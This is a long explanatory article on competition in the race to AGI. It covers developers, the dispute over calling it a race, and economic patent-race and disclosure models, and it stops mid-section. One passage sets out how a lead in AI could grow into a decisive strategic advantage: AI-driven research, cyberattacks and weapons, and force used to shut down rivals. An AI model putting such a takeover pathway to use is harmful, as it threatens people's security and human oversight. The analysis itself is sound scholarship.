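# Competition in the race to AGI: how one developer's breakthrough changes what its rivals do

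## What an AGI race is and what a breakthrough can change in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. An AGI race is a competition to build it first, in which each developer sets its pace, spending and caution partly in response to what the others achieve. A breakthrough is a result that shows a capability other developers did not have or did not know was within reach. It tests whether developers are racing in this sense, because rivals who are racing would be expected to respond to it.

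A frontier developer is a company or state project whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. In December 2026 the clearest examples are OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, trail by some months and publish many of their models for anyone to download. Some rich companies no longer insist on leading. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable letting others lead. Both companies are large investors in Anthropic and in OpenAI, so they lose less by doing so.

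The competitors want revenue, talent, scientific priority (the credit for reaching a result first) and state power. How much coming second matters depends on the prize. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that customers also care about cost, speed and reliability, so a company with a slightly worse model can still sell it, but only one team can be first to a scientific result. People disagree about state power. A country with the second-best AI may be perfectly secure or, in the most pessimistic view, at the mercy of the country with the best. American officials talk as if the gap matters a great deal. The Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with a recording of Secretary Burgum saying that the US cannot lose "the AI arms race" to China.

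### From a visible result to a rival's choices

A breakthrough can change a race through a chain of five steps, and the chain can break at any of them.

1. A result becomes visible, through a product, a paper or a leak.
2. Rivals revise their beliefs about what is possible, how soon, and who is ahead.
3. They move money, staff and computing power, towards the new goal or away from it.
4. The lead shrinks or grows.
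5. Safety choices change: how long to test, what to release, how much risk to accept.

Rivals can revise their beliefs on feasibility news, the information that something can be done, without learning how the leader did it. Arbel and Tokson give OpenAI's o1 as an example. Researchers had long speculated that language models would gain new abilities if they did more computation when answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model of this kind, and kept quiet about its methods. The release showed that the approach worked at scale. Competitors redirected their efforts toward it, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

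The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's speed came from the news alone. DeepSeek may have started similar work earlier, and it probably gained knowledge in other ways too. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

The lead is the distance between the first developer and the next, in capability or in months. In a set of slides, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) guessed that it might be a couple of years where developers share little, a few months where they share a lot, and nothing where they share everything. He put question marks after the first two figures, which are very uncertain. His argument for why the lead matters is stronger than these estimates. If making an AI safe takes extra work after it already functions, or if safe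 operation makes it perform worse at first, a developer with no lead would fall behind by accepting the delay.

Outsiders can measure a developer's lead only by comparing models they can see. A company with a strong internal model, one it uses itself but has not released, may be further ahead than public tests indicate. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back, as Siegler reported in August 2026.

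In economists' models of races, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of reproducing a result. The chance that it has not succeeded after a year is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 54%. If news that the result is possible raises the monthly chance to 10%, that figure falls to about 28%, and the average wait drops from 20 months to 10. In this example, the monthly chance rises because the rival works harder or stops trying the wrong approaches, not because a technique has leaked.

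An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone. For example, two developers may each skip a month of testing to avoid being overtaken by the other. Both might prefer that they both test, but neither gains by testing alone.

### Phases, and what moves a race from one to the next

A phase is a period of a race in which the goal, the participants, and their habits of secrecy and caution stay roughly the same. Most new models change the developers' rankings but not the phase. Writers on AI competition describe four larger shifts that a breakthrough might cause: from doubt to pursuit of a known goal, from publication to secrecy, from companies to states, and from racing to pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up.

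Developers start to pursue a speculative goal they had doubted when it begins to look reachable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as such a turning point because it showed that making language models larger worked. The paper also describes a marked increase in projects that openly aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain, and names Meta and Alibaba among the companies pursuing it.

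Developers have a motive to keep their breakthroughs secret, because rivals can use published methods to overtake them. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. By 2024 OpenAI was withholding the methods behind o1. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect racing to make developers more secretive, and so to make public debate about the risks harder. They add that nothing in AI yet resembles the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

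Governments have so far talked about racing to AGI more than they have acted on it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Yet the U.S. government repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it had not consistently treated AGI development as a race.

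Pacing is the newest of the four. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some development and employees at leading companies called for a slower pace. Siegler compared this period to a yellow flag in motor racing, when nobody may overtake. But the companies had no formal agreement, and Siegler listed less noble explanations, including runaway costs and a shortage of computing power.

### Decisive strategic advantage

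A further shift would end the race by letting the leader hold and extend its advantage indefinitely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, considers it plausible that AI will at some point make this possible. He calls this a "phase change" in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues. Bostrom calls the leader's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. How large it must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

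Amadori and colleagues describe how a modest lead in AI could grow into dominance over all rivals. First, AI systems take over most AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of the AI doing the research, so the developer with the best system improves fastest and the gap widens. Next, the leader applies its systems to industry and to weapons, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences and drone swarms. Finally, it uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. On this account, a lead of a few months could be enough if it came at the right moment.

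An Anthropic pitch deck to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The public record up to August 2026 does not support this prediction. Arbel and Tokson describe companies trading places on the leaderboards every month, and Siegler describes Google taking the lead and then falling behind again. But rankings of released models are weak evidence against the prediction, because the self-reinforcing research would happen on internal models.

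In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), participants debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more realistic path. If AI research abruptly became most of what counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90% of the resources that matter, though he thought such a surprise not too likely. The required gain has fallen since then, because a developer that spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion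 as a billion-dollar team with a 10,000-fold gain.

Arbel and Tokson doubt the first step. They argue that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that AI research would hit limits in chips, factories and electricity that better algorithms can't remove. They also argue that rivals would start catching up as soon as their own systems began to improve themselves. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the military step. He thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to use their weapons.

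### The dispute over the word "race"

This is why some researchers object to the word "race". They argue that it misdescribes the situation and that using it can cause a race.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more states of comparable strength raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending ordinarily grows by 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and may grow by as much as 25%. By one estimate, AI accounted for $5 billion of the US defence budget in 2020, about 0.7% of the total. Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the share was roughly 1% and that the real contest was over which military could adopt the technology successfully.

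The Pentagon's AI funding requests grew quickly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) puts them at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase of about 31% a year. But they are still so small that they barely change the total that Wallace's test measures. Scharre's argument therefore holds for military budgets, but it doesn't cover the companies, which do most of the spending on AI.

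Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that a race to AGI needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he sees little sign that China is trying. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China (2025), report that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the government's plans centre on spreading AI through the economy. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors adds in Transformer that China's main AI blueprint never mentions AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious state effort would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026).

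This evidence is stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Public documents are also poor evidence about any programme that a government wanted to hide.

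The second complaint rests on what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to protect itself, a rival sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates this dilemma, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. Scharre had warned in 2019 that the perception of a race could push every country to deploy unsafe systems; the Center for a New American Security published a summary (CNAS, 2019).

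The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Transformer* has an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that Washington's AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, had undercut those in China who argue for safety guardrails. Scharre's best-documented case is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that was later a factor in a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste cuts testing, but not whether fear of a rival produces the same haste.

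Those who defend the word "race" point to what developers say and do. Siegler writes that "it's a race," though the participants don't like to say so in public. Some do, however. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) denies that an AGI race is under way, but records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both linked a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. Developers' conduct also fits the word. Google hurried to respond to ChatGPT, OpenAI hurried to respond to Google's Gemini 3, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

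Much of the disagreement disappears when the two contests are considered separately. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes a race between a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. The critics mostly agree that the companies are racing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that a race to AGI is under way between American firms. As a description of the superpowers' contest, "race" fits American rhetoric much better than it fits Chinese policy.

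People still disagree about whether either contest has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson think that, short of conquest, there is none, and that whoever leads must keep renewing the lead. Believers in decisive strategic advantage think there is one, and that the first to cross it wins permanently. A developer that shares their view has reason to treat a rival's breakthrough as an emergency, while one that expects to catch up in a few months has time to finish its tests.

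## Economic models: when a rival's success encourages pursuit and when it discourages it

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how a firm reacts when a rival gets ahead, mostly using models of patent races. In these models, several firms pay for research, luck partly decides when each succeeds, and the first to make the discovery takes all or most of the reward. The classic models also assume that everyone sees a success as soon as it happens. Even under these assumptions, a rival's success can make a firm work harder, slow down or quit. The reaction depends on how big the lead is, whether the follower can still overtake, and whether anyone had doubted that the task was possible.

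### What one more rival does

The starting point is the model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), in which several identical firms each invest once, at the start. The more a firm invests, the higher its hazard rate, which is its chance per year of making the discovery. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, so a firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. A new rival increases that sum, so an extra dollar buys a smaller chance of the prize and each firm invests less.

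The discovery still comes sooner, because the newcomer adds more effort than the others withdraw. Suppose two firms each have a discovery rate of 0.5 a year. Their combined rate is 1, so the average wait is a year. If a third firm joins and all three settle at 0.4, the combined rate rises to 1.2 and the average wait falls to ten months, although each original firm's chance of winning drops from a half to a third.

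*Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and reversed the result for effort. In its model, firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. A new rival then makes every firm work harder, because a firm's incentive to hurry is the difference in value between winning now and staying in the race, and the rival lowers the value of staying in. AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay salaries and electricity bills as they go, so theory alone doesn't settle whether one more competitor speeds each of them up.

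Neither model can describe how rivals react to a breakthrough partway through a race. In both, a firm's past work has no effect on its chances of winning, so no firm can be ahead, and the only success rivals can see is the one that ends the race.

### Why a small lead can make the follower quit

In the first model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, published by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in 1983, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on the project. Two equally able firms compete, and one started slightly earlier. The project would be profitable for a firm working alone, but both firms would expect to lose money if both kept going until the discovery. The later firm therefore quits at once, however small the head start. The economists call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for a tiny quantity.

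The argument works backwards from a later date. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only once a firm has enough experience. The leader always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing pays even against an active rival. From then on the leader will never quit, and the follower would lose money by continuing, so the follower must drop out by that date. Because the follower can foresee this, it does better to leave now than to spend money on research it will have to abandon. It quits even though its chance of making the discovery first may be almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

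In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner depends on how far each side has to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A developer that is slightly behind but values the prize far more could therefore drive the other out. In the model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Preemption fails when the follower can leapfrog, or move ahead in knowledge and become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the project into two stages, a preliminary invention and the final product. A less experienced firm may get lucky and complete the first stage before its rival, so it may have reason to stay in the race.

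In the two-stage version, a rival's response to a breakthrough can depend on its experience. Suppose one firm completes the first stage while the other is still working on it, and that the chance of completing the first stage rises with experience while the chance of completing the second is constant. A rival whose experience is below a certain threshold quits when it sees the breakthrough, while a more experienced rival continues because it can expect to complete the first stage soon and compete on equal terms. With some values of the costs and prizes, no amount of experience is enough, and the rival always quits.

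Delayed information also allows leapfrogging. In a third version, luck plays no part and each firm sees its rival's progress one period late. A firm can advance one step per period or, at more than double the cost, two. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind may choose at random between quitting and advancing two steps, hoping to draw level before the leader notices. As the delay shrinks, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower quit, until any lead will do. Better information about rivals can therefore weaken competition.

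### Why effort peaks when firms are level

The firms in the first two of these models can only work or quit. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) let firms choose how hard to work in a race with two equally difficult stages. They proved that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled a race that combines luck with strategy, and also found that the leader works harder and that efforts rise as the gap closes.

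One solution of Grossman and Shapiro's equations shows why. It assumes a prize of 100, no discounting of the future, and a running cost of 10 plus the square of the firm's speed, where speed is its chance of success per unit of time. Both firms start at the same speed. The firm that completes the first stage speeds up by about 6%, and its rival slows by about 30%. If the rival then completes the stage too, both speed up to about 85% above their starting speed.

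Each firm's speed depends on how much its next success would add to the value of its position. At the start, completing the first stage adds about 36. Once the rival has completed it, doing the same only ties the race and adds about 25, so the follower slows down. The leader's next success wins the prize of 100, but its position is already worth about 62, so it gains only 38. When the follower catches up, the leader's position drops to about 33. Winning would then add 67 for either firm, so both work much harder.

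The follower drops out if a tie is worth less than the lowest average cost of achieving one success. In the example, that cost is about 6 and a tie is worth 33, so the follower stays. Grossman and Shapiro found that dropping out is most likely when fixed costs are high, the prize is small, or firms discount the future heavily.

They could not prove that a rival's breakthrough always slows the follower. They constructed a case with two possible speeds in which each firm would prefer a slow race, yet both accelerate after the first success. But in simulations across a wide range of costs, prizes and discount rates, they never found the follower speeding up. In laboratory experiments, people behave partly as the theory predicts. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players compete in such races and found that average effort was highest when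 the players were tied.

Whether a leader's success discourages its rival depends on how knowledge affects the chance of further success. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), a firm's chance of discovery depends on everything it has learned as well as on its current spending. The leader can therefore cut its spending and still have a good chance of success, while the follower may spend more to catch up. According to the survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), the follower always invests more than the leader if extra knowledge brings diminishing returns, but if it brings increasing returns, the follower does so only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

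### Doubt about whether the task can be done

In all these models, firms already know that the discovery is possible and how hard it is. A firm therefore learns from a rival's breakthrough only that it has fallen behind.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, instead assumes that firms do not know the true hazard rate. A rival's success at an intermediate stage then discourages a firm, because the gap has widened and its chance of winning has fallen, but also encourages it, because the project may not be as hard as it had feared. Choi sums up the encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger.

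In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain reads Choi's paper as a reversal of ε-preemption, because a follower that would otherwise have dropped out speeds up instead. This requires that the firms had real doubt beforehand about how difficult the project was, and that it is equally difficult for both. A firm learns little from a rival that succeeded because it had ten times the computing power. A success is also strong evidence only about what the rival achieved, so a model that reasons well shows that reasoning is within reach but is much weaker evidence that AGI is.

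Firms also learn from the absence of a breakthrough. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms grow more pessimistic the longer everyone fails, so they cut their research and may leave the race. In Hussain's version, a firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it were sure of success, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to the task being feasible. Having more rivals raises effort early on, but if no firm succeeds, that probability falls faster, and effort later drops below what a smaller group would have made.

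Hussain's real-world example is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and research fell to a low level. The episode shows how strongly an announcement can attract rivals even when it is wrong. It fits a theory based on rivals' beliefs much better than one based on their position in the race, because a follower that considered only its position would have concluded that it had already lost.

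### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two firms each believe there is a 0.5 chance that a task is feasible. If it is, each firm that works on it succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. The prize is 10, and the work costs each firm 2 a year. A firm's expected return per year is its belief that the task is feasible multiplied by its rate of success and the prize. At the start this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which exceeds the cost, so both firms work.

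Suppose a year passes and neither firm succeeds. With a combined rate of 1 a year, the probability of this is e<sup>−1</sup>, about 0.37, if the task is feasible, and 1 if it is not. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) gives the general formula for updating belief in such a pair of firms. Here, the belief that the task is feasible falls to (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5), or about 0.27. The expected return is now about 1.34 a year, and a firm that looks one year ahead stops.

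Suppose one firm stops, while a rival that is more optimistic or has more money continues alone and succeeds. The firm that stopped now assigns probability 1 to the task being feasible. Whether it resumes depends on how much of the prize remains for whoever comes second.

| Situation | Belief | Prize still available | Expected return per year | Choice at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 10 | 2.50 | Work |
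| A year without success | 0.27 | 10 | 1.34 | Stop |
| Rival succeeds, much remains | 1.00 | 6 | 3.00 | Start again |
| Rival succeeds, little remains | 1.00 | 3 | 1.50 | Stay out |

The firm breaks even when the remaining prize is 4, because its return of 0.5 × 4 equals the cost of 2. If the remaining prize is 3, the rival's success raises the firm's return from 1.34 to 1.50, which is still too low for the firm to resume its pursuit.

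In general, a firm should pursue when belief × rate of success × remaining prize is greater than cost. A rival's success raises belief and lowers the remaining prize, so it improves the return only if belief rises by a larger factor than the prize falls. In the example, belief rises by a factor of 3.7, while the prize falls from 10 to 6, a factor of only 1.7.

The same news makes pursuit less attractive to a firm that was already confident. If the follower's belief had been 0.9, the rival's success would have cut the follower's return from 4.5 to 3, though it would still keep working. A breakthrough should therefore attract firms that had doubts but discourage those that were already confident, so a result that every firm expected should encourage none of them.

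The example is deliberately simple. It ignores the chance that someone else takes the remaining prize first, and a firm that reviewed its position continuously would have stopped after about five months, when its belief fell to 0.4. It also leaves out that each firm has some reason to wait while the other tests whether the task is possible, because a firm that has stopped can learn from its rival's success without funding the attempt. The example also depends on Choi's assumption that no firm can hide a success, which Song and Zhao drop.

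### How well the models fit AI

Pursuit is more attractive in AI than in a patent race, where only the winner collects the prize. AI developers compete for customers repeatedly, and those in second place still earn money, so a developer that falls behind can hope for part of the current market and a better place in the next round.

How much a follower can earn depends on how fiercely the companies would compete once both had the technology. Gilbert points out that if two firms with the same technology would drive the price down to cost, a second firm has no reason to develop it, and the first needs no patent to keep rivals out. AI models are not that alike, and a shortage of computing power limits how many customers the leader can serve, so a follower could still profit. If models became interchangeable and computing power plentiful, that profit could shrink quickly, and news that the technology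 is feasible would no longer be enough to attract imitators.

Recent theory accounts for the profits of the company in second place. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that earn profits continuously, with each firm's profit rising with its own capability and falling with its rival's. The paper is about shared catastrophe, but its two main equilibria also bear on whether a rival's lead discourages pursuit. In one, both firms race at full speed whatever their positions. In the other, the leader sometimes pauses, but a firm that is behind always races. This result depends partly on the assumption that development has no direct cost. If development cost billions of dollars, a follower with low revenue could still find catching up unprofitable.

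The leader's behavior also changes when companies compete for a series of innovations. Gilbert describes a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum in which there are many challengers and each innovation makes the last one worthless. After each breakthrough, the new leader invests less than any challenger, because another success would partly replace profits it already earns. This is the opposite of Grossman and Shapiro's pattern, in which the leader works harder than the follower. AI companies often overtake one another, as in Reinganum's model, but the leading ones have shown little sign of easing off. Gilbert adds that Reinganum's result can reverse when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one. Older, cheaper AI models are often close substitutes for newer ones.

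When there are many rivals, a visible breakthrough can restart several stalled programmes at once, but the followers must then divide what remains, which weakens each one's incentive to return. If two followers in the worked example expected to split the remaining 6 equally, each would expect 3 and neither would return, although either would return if it were the only follower.

The older preemption models require a leader that can be sure of staying ahead, and so far AI companies have not had that assurance. The models would fit better if AI research became self-reinforcing, because leapfrogging might then become impossible. In that case, a follower that cared only about profit should give up as soon as a rival gained a small lead.

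A state might keep racing where a firm would quit. In these models, a firm that quits just stops spending, but a state that feared domination would expect a loss if it stayed behind. The condition for pursuit should therefore add the loss avoided to the prize. In the worked example, a firm with a remaining prize of 3 stays out, but if success would also avert a loss of 2, its return is 2.5 and it pursues. This may be why people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage expect rivals to race hardest where the classic models predict they will quit.

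These models are hard to test on AI companies because outsiders can't observe a developer's beliefs or its estimate of the remaining prize. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT fits several of the models equally well. Google may have learned that customers wanted such a product, or it may have known that already and feared for its position. The most useful evidence would come from developers that took up an approach they had abandoned or never tried after a rival succeeded with it, because Choi's model can explain such a change and preemption can't.

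## Economic models: when a developer reveals a breakthrough and when it hides it

In Choi's model, rivals see every success and learn more about what is feasible from each one. Real developers can usually choose to publish a result, show what it does while keeping the method secret, or say nothing. Their choice depends on how they expect rivals to react, and rivals in turn draw conclusions from what a developer reveals and from its silence.

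### Disclose early, hide late, then leave

Song and Zhao model two equally able firms in a two-stage race. Neither firm knows whether the first stage is feasible. If it is, each firm working on it succeeds at the same constant rate. The second stage is certainly feasible and costs nothing to work on. A firm pays for first-stage research as it goes. It can quit permanently at any time, and its rival doesn't see it leave.

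A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution or keep it secret. If it discloses before the rival succeeds, it wins the whole first prize, but the rival gets the technique and the two compete on equal terms for the second prize. If it keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone. But if the rival also solves the first stage, each firm can expect half of both prizes.

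The solution works backwards from the end of the race:

1. A firm that has gone long enough without success quits, because it has come to doubt that the stage is feasible.
2. A firm that succeeds shortly before that date keeps quiet. Its rival is about to leave, and disclosure would keep the rival in the race and give it the technique.
3. A firm that succeeds early discloses. Its rival will keep trying for a long time and may well succeed, so the firm does better to secure the first prize at once.

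In a numerical example, the first prize is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.2. Disclosure is worth 1.1, the first prize plus an even chance of the second. Secrecy is worth 1.2 if the rival never catches up and 0.6 if it does. A firm should hide its success only if it is at least 83% sure that the rival won't catch up.

Suppose a firm needs a year on average to solve a feasible first stage, and both firms start 80% confident that it is feasible. If research is expensive, at 0.8 a year, firms disclose any success in about the first five weeks, hide any success in the next ten, and then quit. If research costs only 0.2 a year, they disclose for about 70 weeks, and the period of secrecy that follows still lasts ten weeks.

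This overturns Choi's result for late successes. News that a breakthrough is feasible would matter most to a rival that is about to give up, and the successful firm has the most reason to hide its success from that rival. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because a quiet competitor may have failed or may be ahead.

Secrecy can also make firms give up too soon. A firm that suspects its rival of hiding a success expects to gain less from its own, so it quits early when research is expensive. In the expensive case, a single firm with no rival would work for 36 weeks before giving up, while the two competitors together put in only about 31 weeks. If the first stage is feasible, the single firm has a 50% chance of solving it and the pair only 44%. When research is cheap, the pair searches slightly longer than the single firm would.

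### Other reasons to wait

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) model researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them, knowing that whoever discloses first gets the credit. The researchers hold a result back at first and disclose it once it has matured. This reverses the order in Song and Zhao's model because waiting makes the result more valuable here, rather than giving the rival time to leave. More efficient researchers always wait longer than less efficient opponents, so a long silence can be a sign of efficiency.

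An AI developer may keep a new model internal both to improve it before release and in the hope that rivals will abandon the approach in the meantime. Outsiders who see only the delay can't tell these motives apart.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can build a product with an old technology or spend time looking for a faster one. A firm that learns its rival has found the faster technology may stop looking and rush to finish with the old one, because the rival's product is probably close. The discoverer can patent and license the faster technology, or hide it so that the rival keeps looking. The size of the prize also affects this choice.

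Kim and Poggi show that firms hide a discovery if the prize is very large and the law strongly protects anyone who made the same discovery independently. With that protection, a firm that hides its discovery can probably keep using it even if a rival later patents it. If the prize is moderate, firms disclose and license instead. A larger prize can therefore slow innovation. AGI would be an exceptionally large prize, which suggests that developers would hide breakthroughs, but the result is about patents, whereas OpenAI protected o1's methods by not publishing them.

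### Announcing progress to discourage a rival

A developer can often prove that it has succeeded without explaining how. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) gives the example of SpaceX, whose launches show what its rockets can do but not how they work. In Kocourek's model, two firms race to complete two stages, and both firms know that the stages are feasible. Neither sees the other's progress, but a firm that completes the first stage can prove it without giving away any technology.

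A firm's announcement that it has finished the first stage discourages a rival still working on that stage but spurs one that has also finished it, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model. The announcement also leaves the firm less well informed than its rival. It can't tell whether it still has a lead, because a firm never reveals its own success after the other has done so.

The choice therefore depends on how long the rival is likely to stay behind. If research is hard, the first firm to succeed announces its success at once. If research is easy, neither firm ever announces, because each expects the other to catch up soon. At intermediate difficulty, each would like the other to announce first, and they announce only some of the time. Kocourek measures difficulty by the profit a firm with no rivals could expect from the project. Firms announce immediately if that profit is less than about 26%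 of the prize, and never announce if it is more than about 35%. These thresholds come from numerical solutions rather than a general proof.

In this model, a firm that has not succeeded grows surer over time that its rival has, and gradually works less, even if the rival announces nothing. An announcement discourages the firm that is behind sooner.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes two papers from 2026 on the same question. Kocourek and Kováč work out when an announcement discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and co-authors study milestones that show both that a task is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. In their paper, firms disclose a milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger.

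In the earlier worked example, an announcement discourages a rival if the share of the prize that remains is smaller than the probability the rival had previously given to the task being feasible. Even then, the rival quits only if its return no longer covers its cost. An announcement is therefore most likely to deter a rival that was already sure the task was feasible, is well behind, faces high costs and has little to gain from coming second.

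Drug development offers some evidence. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, compared companies' investments in therapeutic areas before and after competitors disclosed that they had begun early clinical trials. Disclosures by strong rivals deterred investment, while those by weak rivals encouraged it. This fits the theory, since progress by a weak competitor suggests the work is easier than it looked. Deterrence is probably weaker in AI, because a patent can shut a late drug out of the market, while the second-best AI model still earns money.

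### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A developer may also have to decide whether to reveal a danger. If its model can find serious flaws in widely used software, for example, a public warning lets others repair the flaws, but it also suggests to rivals that the developer is ahead. Ding models this choice with two laboratories, A and B.

Developer A tests its model and privately learns whether there is verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, and how burdensome it would be to get a report checked by outsiders and remove sensitive details. If it has evidence, it can issue a public warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal A's progress. Defenders respond, for instance by patching software. Developer B sees only whether A issued a warning, and then either keeps to its schedule or brings forward its next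 research push.

The warning gives B reasons both to slow down and to hurry. A confirmed danger makes hurrying riskier, since B would also suffer from an industry-wide accident. But the warning also suggests that A is advanced, because advanced projects find dangers more often, and B gains more from hurrying if A is advanced and the market is still open. In Ding's numerical example, A is advanced in 70% of the cases where it finds a danger, and B gains by hurrying after a warning if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 60%.

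If A published every danger it found, B would always hurry after a warning. But A can stay silent, and an advanced laboratory has more reason to because its lead is more valuable. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 if B pursues it, while a less advanced one loses only 1. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold their findings more often. B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that A is advanced.

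This is also why B hurries only some of the time. Suppose a report is worth 4 to A before costs, and its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. If B never hurried, advanced laboratories and the others would both report whenever the cost was below 4. After a warning, B would be 70% sure that A was advanced and would want to hurry. If B always hurried, advanced laboratories would report only at costs below 1, and the others only at costs below 3. After a warning, B would then be only 44% sure that A was advanced and would not want to hurry.

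In equilibrium, B hurries after 60.6% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then issue a warning if it costs them less than about 2.2, and less advanced ones do so if it costs them less than about 3.4. At a cost of 3, a less advanced laboratory issues the warning and an advanced one with identical evidence stays silent. A warning leaves B exactly 60% sure, so it is indifferent between hurrying and waiting.

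In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and B raises it by 4 if it hurries. A warning therefore reduces risk on average if B hurries less than 75% of the time. The table shows what happens as reporting becomes more rewarding for A.

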